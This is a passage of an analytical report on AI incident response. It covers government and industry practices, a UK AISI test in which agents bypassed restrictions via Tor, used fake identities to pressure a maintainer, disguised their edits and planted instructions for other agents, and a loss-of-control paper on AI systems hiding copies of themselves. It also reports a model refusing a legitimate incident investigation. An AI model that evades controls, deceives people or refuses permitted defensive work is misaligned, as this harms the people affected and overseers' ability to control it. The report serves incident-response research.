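Nelson and colleagues wrote NIST's general guide to incident response mainly with attackers in mind. *AI Incident Management*, which Raunak and Cihon presented at NIST's workshop in May 2026, proposes two categories of AI incident. The first covers attacks on an AI system, such as poisoning its training data. The second covers harm caused by the misuse or malfunction of a system that nobody has compromised.

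NIST's report on the workshop, IR 8621, follows the same division. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* says NIST is considering a version of its general guide with one part for cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly another for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The road map has no deadlines.

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the practices use the term "super intelligence", or SI, because a recent executive order told federal agencies to use it instead of "artificial intelligence". The three agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or safeguards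 its operator imposed. According to National Law Review, this differs from an ordinary cybersecurity incident because the system is the source of the incident rather than its target.

Two other documents are meant for a wider audience. The *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), includes sample playbooks for problems such as poisoned training data and prompt injection. The playbooks use CACAO, a standard format that software can read, so a company can automate some of the steps. The approach book from Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) assumes that incidents are inevitable and puts more weight on detecting them and limiting the damage.

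The October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA call for shutdown policies that cover unintended activity, failed controls, and monitors that stop working or show signs of tampering. Software should automatically stop the affected runs and pause similar agents. Senior leaders must be satisfied with the risk before a run starts or resumes, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. This makes stopping an agent much easier than restarting one, which is sensible for a test that no customer depends on.

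Stopping an AI system would be more expensive for a company that uses it to run its warehouses. Japan AISI warns that owners who can't tell how far an AI incident reaches may suspend far more than they need to. It therefore asks how well people can observe a system and how well they can contain it. CoSAI provides a matrix showing who does each task, who is accountable for it, and whom they must consult or inform. Filling in the matrix in advance would settle who may order a shutdown, though a shutdown at night would still depend on that person being available.

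**Preserving evidence.** Under the October practices, developers should keep the model weights, intermediate checkpoints, test environments and network logs that an investigation needs. They should also keep records of actions that the controls blocked, since these can show what an agent was trying to do. People should verify the key facts, and developers should cross-check them with models from a different family from the one under investigation.

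Saving the environment a model ran in matters because the model may respond differently each time investigators replay the run. Anthropic's research model stopped its attack early in 5.5 percent of replays. At that rate, investigators who replayed the run 20 times would have about a 32 percent chance of never seeing it stop early.

Companies that use someone else's model may not have access to the evidence they need to investigate an incident. Participants in NIST's workshop noted that model providers, resellers and cloud companies can hold the technical records, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. They wanted contracts to include audit rights and commitments to preserve evidence and report incidents. They also recognised that the prompts and outputs investigators need may contain sensitive information.

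Before a restart, the October practices require the developer to rebuild from verified versions of the weights, code and tool settings, and to fix or report every flaw the agent exploited. The developer should then confirm that the monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work, and that the improved controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it.

OpenAI could have passed a narrow version of this last check on 7 July, because its rebuilt package server blocked the flaw agents had already used, but it did not block the one they found next. The October practices partly address this problem by advising developers to expect agents to often find and exploit weaknesses.

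If an incident happens during training, recovery can make the model harder to monitor. If a developer gives a low score to every run in which a monitor catches an agent reaching the internet, the agent may learn to stay off the internet, or it may learn to avoid whatever the monitor notices. The October practices call for "training-safe recovery", which neither reinforces the behaviour nor makes it harder to detect.

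No published test shows that any of these documents shortens incidents. The practices are based on lessons from the summer's incidents and probably would have helped with several of them, but that judgement is made in hindsight. A fairer test would compare how quickly developers contain similar incidents with and without the practices, which are less than two months old.

### Whom the October practices protect

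TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* argues that NIST's practices neglect the outside parties that agents harm. Its author is chief operating officer of Mitiga, which sells cloud security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents between July and October 2026, and about half reached an outside party. None of the affected organisations was training or testing an agent at the time, so the practices were not written for them.

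The article also criticises the definition of a control incident, which requires the agent's actions to be uninstructed. This excludes an agent that follows an attacker's prompt injection or has a backdoor, though the cause makes little difference to a company whose records the agent deletes. The monitoring practice covers the model, its software, the machine and the network, but not the accounts and access tokens through which an agent works in other companies' systems.

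Late notification may be the most serious problem for those companies. According to Infosecurity Magazine, an OpenAI agent researching government spending on medicines got around restrictions on an Australian government portal on 18 June and opened non-public files. Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, heard about it on 10 September, 84 days later. If it kept logs for 90 days, which TechRadar's article calls typical, it had six days left to save the records of the first intrusion. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had broken into three companies, so 90-day logs from the start of those intrusions would already have been gone.

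The practices help victims more than this criticism suggests, because they tell developers to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those that were only a route to another target, and to share timelines and transcripts with the victims' responders. Existing guidance also covers many attacks that use prompt injection. The critics have a stronger point that notification helps only after the developer has found the incident. Anthropic took seven months to find one of its own. A company that keeps its own access logs for a year, where the agents can't reach them, can investigate without waiting for the developer to search the transcripts.

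NIST drew on its experience of testing leading models to write the practices, and received feedback from a task group for organisations that develop and evaluate capable agents. This background may explain the practices' focus. NIST has said later work may cover agentic AI more broadly.

### The UK AI Security Institute's one-hour containment

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had an incident in July 2026 while comparing two simulated networks. Agents using seven models attacked the networks in 122 runs. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the models' safeguards against hacking.

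On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff received an alert that data was leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed malicious code for a real open-source project. AISI's *Incident Report* says staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. They also disabled internal access to the most capable models.

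The agents took 19 unauthorised actions, spread across ten runs. Nine of those runs were with Anthropic's Mythos 5, out of 43 with that model (about one in five), and one was with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, out of 35. In the most serious case, an agent created fake identities and used them to press a project's maintainer to accept its code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code.

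AISI could act quickly because the alert concerned something clearly out of place. The people who understood the test were available, and they could read the transcript without asking another company for it. The runs were on separate virtual machines that no customer relied on, so if AISI had stopped them over a false alarm, it would have lost only some test results. OpenAI had similar control over its machines on 19 July but took much longer to stop its agents.

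Infosecurity Magazine credits the fast containment to AISI's visibility into what the agents were doing, but that is true only of the last hour. The activity had begun days earlier, on 25 July, and AISI acknowledges that general security monitoring found it after the fact because the test had no live monitoring. The activity might have continued for longer if the agent had not used Tor to get around GitHub's restrictions.

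Material that agents had left on the internet remained there after the runs were stopped. One agent had posted messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. AISI worked with GitHub to remove this material and warn the people the agents had contacted. Its investigation found no resulting real-world harm, partly because the maintainer was careful and a suspicious member of the public opened the code only in an isolated environment.

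AISI now plans to require a reason for every grant of internet access and to monitor tests while they run. It is also checking that tasks are solvable, because faulty instructions in some runs led agents to believe that the only solution was outside the test.

### If an AI system escapes control

AISI could end its incident by switching off its own machines. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) considers what to do about incidents that no single operator can end this way. It uses the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition of loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The paper proposes a response for cases where regaining control is extremely costly, and preventive investment for cases where it is impossible.

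Gruetzemacher proposes cutting off what an AI system out of human control needs to keep running: data centres, networks, robots, factories and power. For accidental loss of control, such as many trading agents reacting to one another too fast for people to intervene, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers. These are automatic shutdowns that people can quickly reset, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall sharply. For a system that works against its operators, Gruetzemacher recommends increasingly severe steps, each of which stays in force until someone has verified that the threat is gone.

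The measures fall into three classes, with Class 0 limited to a single facility. Class 1 may restrict networks, cloud regions or robots. Class 2 may shut down power or production across large areas, which the paper acknowledges could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. The paper therefore proposes automatic circuit breakers for Class 2 only in extreme circumstances. A detector that checked once a minute and raised a false alarm only once in a million checks would still trip the breaker by mistake about every two years.

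Containment does not end such an incident, because a system that has hidden copies of its weights on other people's devices may restart when the networks return. Gruetzemacher calls preventing this "threat neutralisation" and admits that it could be very difficult. The surest method would be to leave the restrictions in place indefinitely, and replacing the networks and computers would be nearly as certain. Gruetzemacher doubts that governments would do either unless the damage was already close to existential.

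Gruetzemacher also concedes that recovery from any Class 1 or Class 2 incident would be extremely costly, whether the harm came from the AI system or from the shutdown. Recovery would depend heavily on earlier investment in things like food supplies and spare power capacity. Without it, societies would recover more slowly, and their leaders might hesitate too long before ordering a shutdown.

The paper's largest gap is that it excludes detection and verification from its scope. The response is meant to work even when both are poor, yet the paper requires extremely high confidence that the threat is real before a Class 2 shutdown. If an AI system hid copies of itself, the threat would be hard to verify in the cases where a mistake would do the most harm. Nobody has tested the proposal, and only its smallest measures, such as automatic shutdowns in a single facility, would be easy to rehearse.

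### SecRespond, a test of AI responders

If agents can act faster than people can respond, owners may want AI to help respond too. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, tested how well 23 models investigate a computer after a break-in. The team set up ten machines, carried out a real attack on each over a network, and saved a copy of its disk. They modelled the attacks on alerts and weaknesses from 372 cloud machines that attackers had compromised.

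Each model received the disk copy and the reports from an ordinary security product, then had to write an account of the intrusion and a plan to repair the damage. Only 30 to 40 percent of the attackers' actions set off an alert. The rest left only traces on the disk, such as a changed settings file, so a model that looked only at the alerts would miss most of the attack.

Security experts divided the ten cases into 280 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, a model could earn three points for detection, by finding the problem, giving enough evidence and identifying the cause. It could earn two more for planning, by proposing a fix that was correct and complete. Three AI judges scored every report, and Wang and colleagues averaged their scores.

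| Model | Detection | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (nine cases) | 79.0% | 65.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 78.0% | 54.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 76.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.7% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.8% | 31.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 52.4% | 32.9% |

No model found and fixed everything in any of the ten cases. That is the standard that matters for eradication, but it is demanding because a case has 28 checkpoints on average. A responder with an independent 95 percent chance of handling each checkpoint correctly would get all 28 right only 24 percent of the time.

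All 23 models did better at detection than at planning. Their first steps were often right, such as stopping a malicious program or deleting a file, but they then failed to replace the leaked credentials, block the intruder's outgoing connection or check that the company's own service still worked after the clean-up. GPT-5.5 had the highest detection score in the easiest case, 96.5 percent, but scored 33.3 percent for its repair plan.

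The models also had trouble detecting persistence, the mechanisms that let an intruder keep access after a restart or a clean-up. They averaged 58.8 percent on these, compared with 75.4 percent on malicious files, programs and network addresses. A conventional scanner scored 2.1 percent on persistence, while the weakest model scored 38.4 percent. AI responders can therefore add a lot to existing tools, though they can't yet be relied on alone.

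Opus 4.7 ranks first with a combined average of 72.4 percent, but Wang and colleagues left out a case that it refused to investigate, involving a worm that spread through npm packages. Hosted models had similarly refused to help Hugging Face in July. If the refusal had counted as zero, Opus 4.7's average would have been about 65 percent, behind six other models. It still leads Opus 4.6 on the nine cases that both completed, but the refusal would matter more to responders with the worm on their network.

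### Whether harder attacks lower the scores

Wang and colleagues conclude that models do worse as attacks grow longer and broader. The averages for each case, across all models that produced a report, only partly support this. The second column gives the number of techniques each attack used from ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods.

| How the attack began | Techniques | Detection | Planning |
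|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in Log4j, a Java logging library | 11 | 85% | 56% |
| Docker control interface open to the internet | 9 | 74% | 54% |
| Redis database without a password | 8 | 70% | 53% |
| Guessed SSH password | 9 | 69% | 47% |
| Flaw in Next.js, a web framework | 10 | 68% | 52% |
| Jenkins, a tool for building software | 8 | 65% | 47% |
| Flaw in ASP.NET, on Windows | 4 | 65% | 28% |
| Flaws in two Java components, Shiro and Fastjson | 8 | 63% | 46% |
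| Malicious npm package | 9 | 58% | 41% |
| Remote desktop, on Windows | 3 | 58% | 47% |

The attack with the most techniques was the easiest, and the two with the fewest were among the hardest. But the number of techniques is only a rough measure of complexity. The list for the remote-desktop attack omits steps that its description includes, such as a disguised service and a scheduled task, and the count doesn't reflect that the hard cases required models to connect evidence from several programs. Familiarity may also have affected the results, because Log4j is a famous flaw that the models knew well, and two of the four hardest cases were the only ones on Windows. Ten cases are too few to separate the effects of complexity and familiarity.

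SecRespond provides even less evidence about how system size affects incident response, because each case involves one compromised machine. A model that investigates one disk well might fail to work out which of 3,000 servers to examine, or in what order to restart services that depend on one another.

The test is also easier than a real incident in some ways. The disk copy is frozen, so no intruder reacts to the investigation, and the models write plans without carrying them out. A command that would have deleted the company's database loses points but does no damage. Three of the tested models also served as judges and may have favoured reports like their own, although averaging their scores limits the effect of any one judge. However, the tested models are already behind today's best, which would probably do better, since scores rose by about nine points in both categories from Opus 4.5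 to Opus 4.7.

### When to let software act without asking

AI already saves responders a lot of time in analysis, and noze reports that Hugging Face could not practically have reconstructed the July attack by hand. When asked in a debrief that SANS describes, responders said their work had mostly been the standard playbook, done faster. An error in the AI's analysis wastes time or leaves something undiscovered, but people can still correct it before acting.

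Letting software act on its conclusions saves more time but carries more risk. On the busiest day of the Hugging Face attack, the agents took one action every 11 seconds. At that pace, they would take about 110 more actions while a team spent 20 minutes isolating a machine. But automation can do harm, as the health checks did in the AWS outage of October 2025.

Whether to isolate a machine automatically or wait for a person to check the alert depends on how likely the alert is to be real and what each mistake would cost. Suppose waiting on a genuine alert allows $50,000 of extra damage. If wrongly isolating an employee's laptop costs $500, automatic isolation is worthwhile whenever the alert has more than about a 1 percent chance of being real. If the machine handles logins for the whole company and wrongly isolating it costs $200,000, the chance has to exceed 80 percent.

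Mistakes do less harm when responders can reverse them. Disconnecting a machine or suspending a token is usually easy to undo, but deleting files is not, and it may destroy evidence. SecRespond's results suggest that a model can safely propose the first containment steps, but that a person should check the repair plan for missing steps. Neither a model nor a person could have undone most of the coding incidents in the tests of AIR, the response system for agents.

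An automated responder also gives an intruder a new target. It needs broad permissions to isolate machines and revoke credentials, so anyone who takes it over can use those permissions. An AI responder also reads files and logs that the intruder may have written. During AISI's test, an agent planted instructions where it expected other AI systems to read and follow them. Under the October practices, developers should assume that a model's output may contain attacks on whatever is monitoring it.

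Owners can limit this risk by letting the AI recommend an action from a short list and having ordinary software check that the action is allowed. The intruder could then trick the responder into isolating a healthy laptop but not into deleting backups. Owners can also make mistakes less expensive, for example by keeping a second login server ready. For the company in the example, this might cut the cost of wrongly isolating the first server from $200,000 to $10,000. Automatic isolation would then be worthwhile if the alert had at least a 17 percent chance of being real.
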